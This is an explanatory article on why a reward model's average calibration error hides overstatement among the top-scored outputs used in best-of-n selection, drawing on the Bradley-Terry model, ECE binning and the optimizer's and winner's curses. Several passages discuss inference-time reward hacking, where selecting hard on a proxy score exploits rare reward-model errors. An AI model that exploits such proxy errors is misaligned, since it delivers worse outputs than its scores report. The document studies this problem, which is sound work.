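# Why average calibration misleads when only top-scored outputs are used

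## What do a reward model's score and its average calibration error tell us?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a score, a single number used as an estimate of the output's quality. The true value is the output's actual quality, which might be whether a maths answer is correct or how a trusted judge would rate an essay. Finding the true value is usually slow or expensive, so developers use the cheaper score to decide which outputs to show users and which outputs to train a language model to produce. In both cases they favour the outputs with the highest scores.

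Researchers often check a reward model's scores by measuring calibration error, the average difference between the true values the scores predict and the true values observed, across every output in a test set. The outputs developers use are a small and unusual part of that set, so the error among them can be large even when the average is small.

### Scores and how developers use them

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict those marks. The Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. In the form that the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each output $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$,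 where $r_i$ is the score, turns this into

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that the judge prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability for the output that the judge preferred. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred output 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower.

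A Bradley-Terry reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two outputs' scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, which is why, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a single score has no probabilistic meaning on its own. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the amount added can differ between prompts without changing the training loss. A score of 4 on one prompt may therefore belong to a worse answer than a score of 1 on another.

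The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n. The developer draws n outputs for one prompt from the base policy (the language model before any selection or further training), scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this as the default way to improve answers at serving time, since it doesn't change the language model's weights.

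Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To keep the new policy $\pi$ near the base policy $\pi_0$, developers usually subtract a penalty. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as maximising a regularised value, which for a single prompt is

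$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over outputs sampled from $\pi$, and the penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence. The multiplier $\beta$ can be very small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers used 0.001 with a divergence typically below 100, so the penalty was typically under 0.1 points of score. By the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of 0.1 moves a preference from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers suspected that they could have dropped the penalty.

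### Calibration and its average

A score is calibrated if, among the outputs that receive score $s$, the average true value is $s$. Scores and true values must therefore be on the same scale. If answers are either correct (1) or incorrect (0), the score has to be a probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

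A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a set of scores is. It splits the score range into bins and plots the fraction of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it mark scores that are too high. The diagram doesn't show how many outputs each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and brings the bin sizes back in. As Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht defined it in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), with ten bins, it is

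$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar v_b - \bar s_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ outputs fall in bin $b$, $\bar s_b$ is their average score and $\bar v_b$ is the fraction of them that are correct. For concreteness, here is an invented set of 10,000 scored maths answers in five bins.

| Score range | Outputs | Share | Average score | Fraction correct | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
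| 0–0.2 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 3,400 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2,400 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.0048 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.0182. This looks excellent and is a fair description of a typical output from this pool, but the scores in the top bin are 20 points too high, and best-of-n takes most of its outputs from that bin once n is large. The top bin's gap adds little to the ECE because each gap is weighted by the bin's share of outputs. A gap can't exceed 1, so a bin that holds 2% of the outputs can add at most 0.02 to the ECE, even if every answer in it is wrong.

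The same arithmetic hides errors in any small group. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports that models trained to predict 25 clinical conditions in intensive-care patients had a low overall ECE but were severely miscalibrated on individual conditions, particularly the rarer ones.

### How the bins change the answer

The ECE of 0.0182 also depends on where the bin edges fall. Scores in the 0.4–0.6 bin are a little too low and scores in the 0.6–0.8 bin a little too high, so merging those two bins lets the errors partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.0122. With a single bin for everything, it is 0.0026. Merging bins never raises the ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that errors can also cancel within an unmerged bin. If half the outputs in a bin have score 0.45 and are correct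 55% of the time, while the other half have score 0.55 and are correct 45% of the time, the bin's gap is zero even though the higher-scored outputs are correct less often.

Narrower bins hold fewer outputs, so the calibration error measured in each is noisier. If the invented test set had 1,000 answers instead of 10,000, the top bin would hold 20. With a true success rate of 70%, the fraction correct among 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a perfectly calibrated score would show a gap of about 8 points on average by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes choosing the number of bins as a trade-off between bias (few bins) and variance (many bins).

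One common remedy is to put the same number of outputs in every bin. Work surveyed in *Understanding Model Calibration* found this less biased than using bins of equal width, but it can make errors among the top scores harder to see. In the invented data, five bins with equal counts would group the 200 top answers with the next 1,800, and the 20-point error would appear as a gap of about 3 points (assuming the error is even across the 0.4–0.6 range).

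More data does not remove the difficulty entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem about the squared version of ECE. If the scores can take any value in some interval around $c$, then for every estimator there are distributions of data on which its average misses the true value by at least $c(1-c)/2$, or by an amount arbitrarily close to that. At $c = 0.5$ this is 0.125, whatever the sample size. This happens because a continuous score hardly ever repeats exactly, so an estimator has to assume that outputs with similar scores have similar success rates. Chatterjee and Barber consider that assumption mild for ordinary classifiers and use it to build an alternative to ECE that compares outputs with neighbouring scores. In practice, then, the theorem is a reason to ask which bins were used to compute a reported ECE, rather than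 to give up on measuring calibration.

### Calibrated to what?

Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded, so researchers must convert them to probabilities before computing an ECE, usually with the Bradley-Terry rule itself. The ECE then measures calibration on pairs of outputs. If the model is well calibrated, judges prefer output A 88% of the time when the score gap implies an 88% probability that they will.

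Reward-model papers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE) of predicted preference probabilities. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes ECE as a common measure for these probabilities and uses it that way. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also computes ECE and reliability diagrams from preference predictions, using ten bins. The Anthropic researchers plotted how often their models agreed with human judges against the score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely, while those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

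They found this somewhat reassuring for reinforcement learning, provided that scores stay within the range of the calibration test. They also found that agreement with judges fell when both outputs in a pair scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised the threshold. Some of this decline would occur even in a perfectly calibrated model, because two high-scoring outputs tend to have similar scores, and the rule predicts agreement close to 50% for similar scores. The researchers list this effect along with two more concerning ones: good outputs are harder to tell apart, and the training data contain few of them.

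*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models from the benchmark RewardBench 2 on sets of four outputs instead of pairs. It converted each model's four scores for a prompt into probabilities that each output is the best of the four, then computed the ECE of those probabilities. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Comparing four outputs is closer to what best-of-n does, but the probabilities are still relative, so a reward model can be perfectly calibrated about which output a judge would pick even when all four are wrong.

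Calibration to true value is a stronger condition, under which 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested this condition on process reward models, which score partial solutions step by step. The true value of a step is the chance that the language model, continuing from there, reaches the right final answer. The paper estimated this chance by sampling many continuations and counting the correct ones. Even state-of-the-art process reward models gave scores that were too high, more so for weaker language models and for harder problems unlike the training data. A low ECE on preference pairs would not have ruled this out, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any preference probability.

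### Overstatement and regret

Two different things can go wrong when a developer picks the output with the highest score. The score of the chosen output may be higher than its true value, which is overstatement. Or a better output may have been available, and the true value lost by passing it over is regret. If the candidates have scores $s_i$ and true values $v_i$, and $i^*$ is the candidate with the highest score, then

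$$\text{overstatement} = \mathbb{E}[s_{i^*} - v_{i^*}], \qquad \text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i v_i - v_{i^*}\bigr],$$

with both averages taken over prompts and over the draws of candidates.

Suppose one prompt has four candidates, A to D, which a trusted judge would rate 0.70, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.35. The table shows the outcome under four sets of scores.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Chosen | Overstatement | Regret |
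|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| the same scores, squared | A | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| the same scores, minus 0.25 | A | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 for every candidate | one at random | 0.00 on average | 0.15 on average |

Squaring and subtracting are strictly increasing operations on these scores, and for any strictly increasing function $g$, $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$. The top candidate therefore remains the same, and so do its true value and the regret. Overstatement changes by $g(s_{i^*}) - s_{i^*}$, which can take any value. Gui and colleagues state the general result that the average true value of best-of-n depends on the scores only through their ranks. Park and colleagues observe the same of process reward models, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers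 that abstain when their confidence is low. Many standard repairs for miscalibration are increasing rescalings. For example, dividing every raw score by one well-chosen positive constant before converting it to a probability can greatly reduce the ECE, but best-of-n will still return exactly the same outputs.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case. Park and colleagues warn that a predictor which returns the overall average for every input gets an ECE of zero. Such a predictor is useless for choosing between outputs because it gives them all the same score.

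ECE is therefore a poor guide to regret. In the invented set of 10,000 answers, the top bin's scores were 20 points too high, but choosing from it was still right because its answers were correct more often than those in any other bin (70%, against 67% in the bin below). If 120 of its 200 answers had been correct instead of 140, the ECE would have risen only from 0.018 to 0.020, but choosing a top-bin answer over one from the bin below would have lowered accuracy by 7 points on average.

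Overstatement is itself a problem when someone acts on the size of the score. Park and colleagues use a success probability $p$ to decide how many solutions to sample. Getting at least one correct solution with probability $C$ takes about $\log(1-C)/\log(1-p)$ samples. For $C = 0.99$ and a score of 0.5, that means 7 samples. If the true chance is 0.2, 21 samples are needed, and 7 contain a correct solution only 79% of the time.

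The invariance can fail when recalibration creates ties. Some calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, fit a step function to the scores, which gives the same score to some outputs that previously had different ones. The way ties are broken can then change which output is chosen. The invariance also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which depends on the size of score differences as well as their order. Doubling every score doesn't change the best-of-n choice, but in training it has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$.

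## Which part of the score range does best-of-n use?

Best-of-n takes most of its outputs from a slice at the top of the score range, which gets narrower as n grows. If ties between scores are rare, the width of that slice depends only on n, not on the reward model, prompt or base policy. One formula therefore gives the weight that an error anywhere in the range carries after selection.

### The winner's rank

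Scores on different prompts may not be comparable, so the calculation uses ranks instead. An output's rank $u$ is the fraction of the base policy's outputs for the same prompt that score lower. An output with $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of them. The rank of a new output from the base policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is at most $u$ with probability $u$.

The winner of n independent draws has a rank of at most $u$ only if all n draws do. This happens with probability $u^n$, and differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

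$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

With one draw, the density of the winner's score quantile $u$ is 1 everywhere. With two draws it is $2u$, so winners still come from the whole range. With 64 draws it is 64 at the top and practically zero at the middle. The share of winners that come from the top fraction $\delta$ of scores is $1-(1-\delta)^n$.

| n | From the top 10% | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% | From the bottom half |
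|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 16 | 81% | 14.9% | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47.4% | 6.2% | almost none |
| 256 | almost all | 92.4% | 22.6% | almost none |

The first row corresponds to an ordinary average over all outputs, such as the ECE. At n = 64, only outputs in about the top 6% by score count for more than they do in the ECE, and the rest count for less.

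In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. They find that going from one draw to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, while for large n the outcome depends on the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. An ordinary pairwise test of a reward model is therefore a much more direct test of best-of-2 than of best-of-256.

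### From ranks to true values

The response curve $Q(u)$ is the average true value of outputs with rank $u$. Write $V(n)$ for the average true value of the winner. Each of the n draws is equally likely to win, and a draw with rank $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ all rank lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Adding up over the n draws gives

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Gui and colleagues prove the identity this way and credit the method to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). Suppose $Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.4u$. The average rank of the winner is $n/(n+1)$, so $V(n) = 0.3 + 0.4\,n/(n+1)$. This is 0.50 for one draw, 0.62 for four and 0.69 for 64, so the first three extra draws add 0.12 and the next sixty add only 0.07.

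*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same integral for the simpler case where the score is itself the quantity of interest. The curve inside the integral is then the score at each rank, which can't fall as the rank rises, so extra draws never lower $V(n)$. When the true value differs from the score, $Q$ can have any shape, including shapes that make $V(n)$ eventually fall.

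Since the weights $n u^{n-1}$ are the same for every prompt, one can average the response curves over prompts first and integrate afterwards. In practice researchers estimate $Q$ from a finite pool of labelled outputs. If a pool holds $K$ outputs for a prompt, and best-of-n draws n of them without replacement, the output with the $j$-th lowest score wins with probability

$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{K}{n}.$$

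One pool of 256 labelled outputs per prompt gives an estimate of $V(n)$ for every n up to 256. Best-of-n selects the pool's top-scored output whenever it is among the n draws, so that output's label has weight $n/K$ in the estimate, where $K = 256$ is the pool size. At n = 64 the weight is 25%, compared with 0.4% in a plain average over the pool. At n = 256 the estimate for each prompt depends on a single label.

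### Selection multiplies an error by at most n

The density $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n. The winner can come from a given region of scores only if at least one of the n draws lands there, which has probability at most n times the region's share of all outputs. This bound holds for any region, even when scores tie.

This limits how far overstatement can exceed the ECE. Suppose that all prompts share one response curve and one distribution of scores, and let $s(u)$ be the score at rank $u$. Then

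$$\text{overstatement} = \int_0^1 \bigl(s(u)-Q(u)\bigr)\,n u^{n-1}\,du \;\le\; n\int_0^1 \bigl|s(u)-Q(u)\bigr|\,du = n \times \text{ECE},$$

where the ECE uses bins narrow enough that errors don't cancel inside them. The assumption about prompts matters. If scores near 0.8 are too high on one prompt and equally too low on another, the ECE of the pooled data can be zero while the winners on the first prompt are badly overstated. For a single prompt the bound always holds, but with the ECE of that prompt alone.

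Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the same factor to a different kind of error, which is how often a reward model ranks two base-policy outputs differently from their true values. This rate can be at most n times as high when one of the two outputs is a best-of-n winner. They note that a reward model learns from "typical" outputs, so nothing guarantees that its low error on those carries over to the winners. They also describe limiting the factor by drawing many outputs and returning a random one from the top $1/M$ of them. With 256 draws and a random pick from the best 16, the factor is at most 16, and it stays at 16 if both numbers double.

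Overstatement comes close to its upper bound, n × ECE, when all the errors are scores that are too high and they fall within a top fraction $\delta$ much smaller than $1/n$. If the errors are equally large throughout that fraction, overstatement is $(1-(1-\delta)^n)/(n\delta)$ times the bound, which is about 95% of it when $n\delta$ is 0.1 and 63% when $n\delta$ is 1.

The bound is loose in most other cases. If every score is 0.02 too high, overstatement is 0.02 for every n, but the bound at n = 64 is 1.28, which is useless when true values lie between 0 and 1. The invented set of 10,000 maths answers is more typical. Its ECE was 0.0182, so the bound at n = 64 is 1.16. If all the answers came from prompts with the same curve and the gap were constant within each bin, 73% of winners would come from the top bin, where scores are 0.20 too high, and nearly all the rest from the bin below, where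 they are 0.03 too high. Overstatement would then be about 0.15, which is more than eight times the ECE but far less than the 64 times that the bound allows.

The bound is also loose when outputs repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n picks the better-scored one with probability $1-1/2^n$, so its weight never quite doubles, however large n is. In general, if the top-scored output has probability $\varepsilon$ under the base policy, selection multiplies its weight by $(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n)/\varepsilon$, which is never more than $1/\varepsilon$. Ties have the same effect. If a reward model gives its maximum score to 20% of outputs and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the weight of those outputs grows at most fivefold. Long answers hardly ever repeat word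 for word, so the relevant factor for them is n unless the reward model produces many ties.

Using n × ECE as a guarantee requires more precision than most tests can provide. To guarantee an overstatement below 0.05 at n = 64, the ECE would have to be below 0.0008. With 10,000 labelled answers in five bins like those of the invented set, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of about 0.007 by chance. A developer who needs to know the overstatement at a large n has to examine the top of the score range directly.

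### An error in the top 1%

Suppose the scores for every prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an output's score equals its rank. The scores are right except in the top 1%, where they are 0.5 too high. An output with a score of 0.995 therefore has a true value of 0.495 on average. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which would count as excellent calibration in any test.

The winner's score is 0.5 too high if it falls in the top 1% and correct otherwise, so the average overstatement is $0.5\,(1-0.99^n)$. The winner's average true value is its average score, $n/(n+1)$, minus this overstatement.

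| n | Average score of winner | Average true value | Overstatement | n × ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.074 | 0.080 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.747 | 0.237 | 0.320 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 1.280 |

At n = 4 the developer would hardly notice the problem. Overstatement is 47 times the ECE at n = 64 and 92 times at n = 256. By n = 256 the average true value has fallen back near that of a random output, even though the average score has kept rising. The individual scores and the ECE are the same in every row.

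If the scores are instead wrong only in the bottom 1%, where they are 0.5 too low, outputs that score about 0 are worth about 0.5, and the ECE is again 0.005. The winner comes from the bottom 1% only if all n draws do, which has probability $0.01^n$. With two draws, the error changes the average gap between the winner's score and its true value by 0.00005, a hundredth of the ECE, and with four draws by 0.000000005. Two reward models with the same ECE, one with the error at the top and the other with it at the bottom, can thus differ in overstatement by 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale at n = 64.

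Some analyses use squared error instead of the ECE. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much true value best-of-n loses relative to a good comparison policy. One term of the bound grows as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error over the base policy's outputs. The same expression limits overstatement, because selection multiplies the mean squared error by at most n, and an average error can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error. In the example with the error at the top, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The squared-error bound is 0.40 at n = 64, slightly looser than n × ECE, and 0.80 at n = 256, when n × ECE exceeds 1. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so the mean squared error is more sensitive than the ECE to a rare but severe defect.

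Huang and colleagues also prove that losses of this size can occur. They construct cases in which the loss grows as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. In these cases, the reward model's errors fall on outputs that the base policy rarely produces and that appear only when n is fairly large, much like the top 1% here.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real model outputs with constructed true values. They had Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, write 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and scored them with a reward model. They set the true value equal to the score, except among the top-scored few per cent, where they made it fall as the score rose. The winner's true value first increased with n and then dropped. When the reversal was confined to the top 5%, a softer rule that sometimes passes over the highest-scored draw achieved about 10% higher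 true value than plain best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. The rank formula gives 92% as the share of winners that come from the top 5% at n = 50. Because the researchers chose the error themselves, the experiment confirms the arithmetic but does not show how often real reward models have such a defect.

### A defect stays hidden until n is about 1/δ

The worked example has a general form, which Gui and colleagues state as a lemma. Take two response curves that agree everywhere except in the top fraction $\delta$, with all true values between 0 and 1. Their best-of-n values, $V(n)$ and $V'(n)$, satisfy

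$$|V(n)-V'(n)| \;\le\; 1-(1-\delta)^n \;\le\; n\delta.$$

This holds because the curves can give different results only when the winner comes from the top fraction $\delta$, which happens with probability $1-(1-\delta)^n$. If the two curves differ by a constant $c$ throughout the top fraction, then $V(n)$ and $V'(n)$ differ by exactly $c\,(1-(1-\delta)^n)$.

If a defect affects only the top 1% of scores, best-of-n shows about 10% of its full effect at n = 10, 63% at n = 100 and 95% at n = 300. For a defect in the top 0.1%, reaching the same percentages takes ten times as many draws. The effect becomes large around $n = 1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of outputs in the affected region, because it takes an average of $1/\delta$ draws to get one output from that region.

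Good results at small n are therefore weak evidence about large n. Suppose a developer measures $V(n)$ to within 0.01 for n up to 256. A defect in the top 1/25,600 of outputs could not change any of those measurements by more than 0.01, even if it made every affected output worthless. Yet at n = 100,000, 98% of winners would come from the affected region. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite range of tests, some response curve fits all the results as closely as one likes but still brings the winner's true value back to the average value of a random output as n grows. Few developers draw 100,000 outputs for one prompt, so for best-of-n alone the practical advice is to test at the n one intends to use. Training against the score weights the range differently and can also favour outputs that are very rare under the base policy.

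We can bound a defect's effect without knowing beforehand which part of the score range it occupies. Gui and colleagues also consider a reward model that gives each output a wrong score with some small probability $\pi$, for any reason and by any amount. If none of the n draws is affected, best-of-n selects the same output as it would without the defect, so the defect can change $V(n)$ by at most $1-(1-\pi)^n$, or roughly $n\pi$ when $n\pi$ is small. A bug that garbles one score in 10,000 can change the average result of best-of-16 by at most 0.0016. But if the garbled scores are usually very high, the affected outputs are selected nearly every time they appear, and at n = 10,000 at least one appears in 63% of cases.

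## Why does the best-looking of many estimates disappoint?

The last section's examples had defects in one part of the score range, but selection also causes overstatement when the errors are random and don't tend to be high or low for any option. The highest of several estimates tends to be one that happened to come out too high, so the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, the practice of estimating what each option is worth before choosing one.

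### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of exactly 0. An analyst estimates each one independently, with a normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who takes it at face value expects 0.85 and gets 0. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces averages of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. These averages scale with the standard deviation of the errors, so if it were 10 points, the best-looking of ten equal options would disappoint by about 15 points on average.

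The overstatement in this example is 0.85, but regret is zero because no other option was better. Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in his blog post *The optimizer's curse*, where he says the curse is in the optimistic valuation, not the decision.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, with the same errors as before. The disappointment figures below come from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the original figures because the simulation behind them was faulty.

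| Gap Δ between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. Part of that disappointment comes from correct choices. The best option is more likely to win when its error is positive, so its estimate tends to be too high when it wins.

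The disappointment is smaller when the options share some of their error. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors always agree, the average disappointment is zero. For normal errors with a correlation of $\rho \ge 0$ between every pair, the disappointment is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 0.85 to 0.60. Part of a reward model's error on a prompt may be common to all the candidates, and only the part that differs between them contributes to the curse.

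### Why the average surprise is never positive

The result doesn't depend on normal errors or on options of equal value. In Smith and Winkler's notation, $\mu_i$ is the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ is its estimate, which differs from the $V(n)$ used earlier for the winner's true value. The estimates are unbiased if, whatever the true values are, each estimate equals its option's true value on average. Harrison and March (1984) had already called what a decision delivers minus what the decision-maker expected "postdecision surprise", and a negative surprise is a disappointment.

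Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\mu_k - V_k \;\le\; \mu_k - V_b \;\le\; \mu_b - V_b.$$

The left inequality holds because $V_k \ge V_b$, which is why the analyst chose $k$. The right one holds because $\mu_b \ge \mu_k$. The true values alone determine which option is $b$, so $\mu_b - V_b$ averages zero over the errors. The average surprise $\mathbb{E}[\mu_k - V_k]$ is therefore at most zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof in this form and adds that the average is zero only if the estimates are certain to pick out the best option.

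The best-looking option tends to disappoint because the same error affects both which option is chosen and how much it is estimated to be worth. Suppose the analyst chooses using one set of estimates, then obtains a second, independent and unbiased estimate of the chosen option. The second estimate's error did not affect the choice, so the difference between that estimate and the option's actual value is zero on average, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows.

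### Oil leases and jars of coins

Petroleum engineers described a close relative of the curse long before 2006. In 1971, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield published an article on sealed-bid auctions for drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer, that article was the first to use the term "winner's curse". The oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to every company, but each company makes its own estimate of the amount. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. The engineers used this to explain why the industry's investments in the Gulf of Mexico had earned less than intended. *On Competitive Bidding* later presented a mathematical model of such auctions that supported the hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil leases.

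The bids in these auctions varied widely. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to the engineers' figures that Thaler (1988) reviews in *The Winner's Curse*. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler considers these figures consistent with a winner's curse but not proof that anyone behaved irrationally.

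Evidence on what the leases eventually earned is mixed. Thaler cites a 1983 analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases, which found that 62% of the leases were dry and that the average lease lost $192,128 in present value, at a 12.5% discount rate. A 1987 analysis of the same sales used different assumptions about discounting and prices and found that the firms would have been profitable, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. According to the survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, economists have often hotly debated whether the effect exists.

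Experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter knows the true value. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Thaler reports that each jar was worth $8.00 and that the students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids in 48 auctions averaged $10.01, an average loss of $2.01 per jar. Someone who knew only that the estimates were almost $3 too low on average would have expected the winners to pay too little.

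Thaler distinguishes two ways a winner can be cursed. The winner may pay more than the prize is worth, or the prize may be worth less than the winner estimated. The second, overstatement, can happen even to a bidder who makes a profit.

### Many estimates of one prize, or one estimate each of many options

In an auction of this kind, several bidders estimate the value of a single prize, whereas Smith and Winkler's decision-maker has one estimate for each of several options. Best-of-n is an example of the decision-maker's problem, because one reward model scores n different outputs.

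In the auction, all bidders are estimating the same true value, so the highest estimate is the one with the largest error (assuming the bidders' estimates are equally biased, or not biased at all). Adding bidders raises the winning estimate but doesn't change the value of the prize. When the options differ in true value, a high estimate partly reflects real quality, so adding options raises both the winning estimate and the winner's true value.

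Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for each case. Let $c_n$ be the average maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten), and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the errors. With normal, independent errors, the winner of an auction for a common prize overestimates it by $\sigma c_n$. For a choice among n options whose true values also vary normally, the overestimate is

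$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;c_n,$$

where the reliability $\alpha$ is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences between options. If half the variance is real, the disappointment is 29% smaller than in the auction.

The two situations also differ in what the chooser knows. A bidder sees only its own estimate, so it learns from winning that every rival probably estimated less. A rational bidder allows for this in advance and makes a larger allowance when there are more rivals. People find this hard. In experiments by Kagel and Levin that Thaler describes, bidders in small groups earned 65% of the profit that equilibrium theory predicted. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively instead of more cautiously, and so lost $0.88 per auction when theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

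A decision-maker who can see all n estimates learns nothing more from the fact that one is the highest. If she has already adjusted each estimate correctly for its likely error, she doesn't need to adjust the highest one again for the number of options compared.

### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

The correct adjustment depends on a distinction between two averages:

$$\text{unbiased: } \mathbb{E}[V\mid\mu]=\mu, \qquad\qquad \text{calibrated: } \mathbb{E}[\mu\mid V]=V.$$

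We can check whether estimates are unbiased by collecting the options with a true value of 2 and seeing whether their estimates average 2. Checking calibration uses a different group, the options with an estimate of 2, and tests whether their true values average 2. Many options in this second group are worth less than 2 and were overestimated by chance. If high true values are rare, these options outnumber those worth more than 2 that were underestimated.

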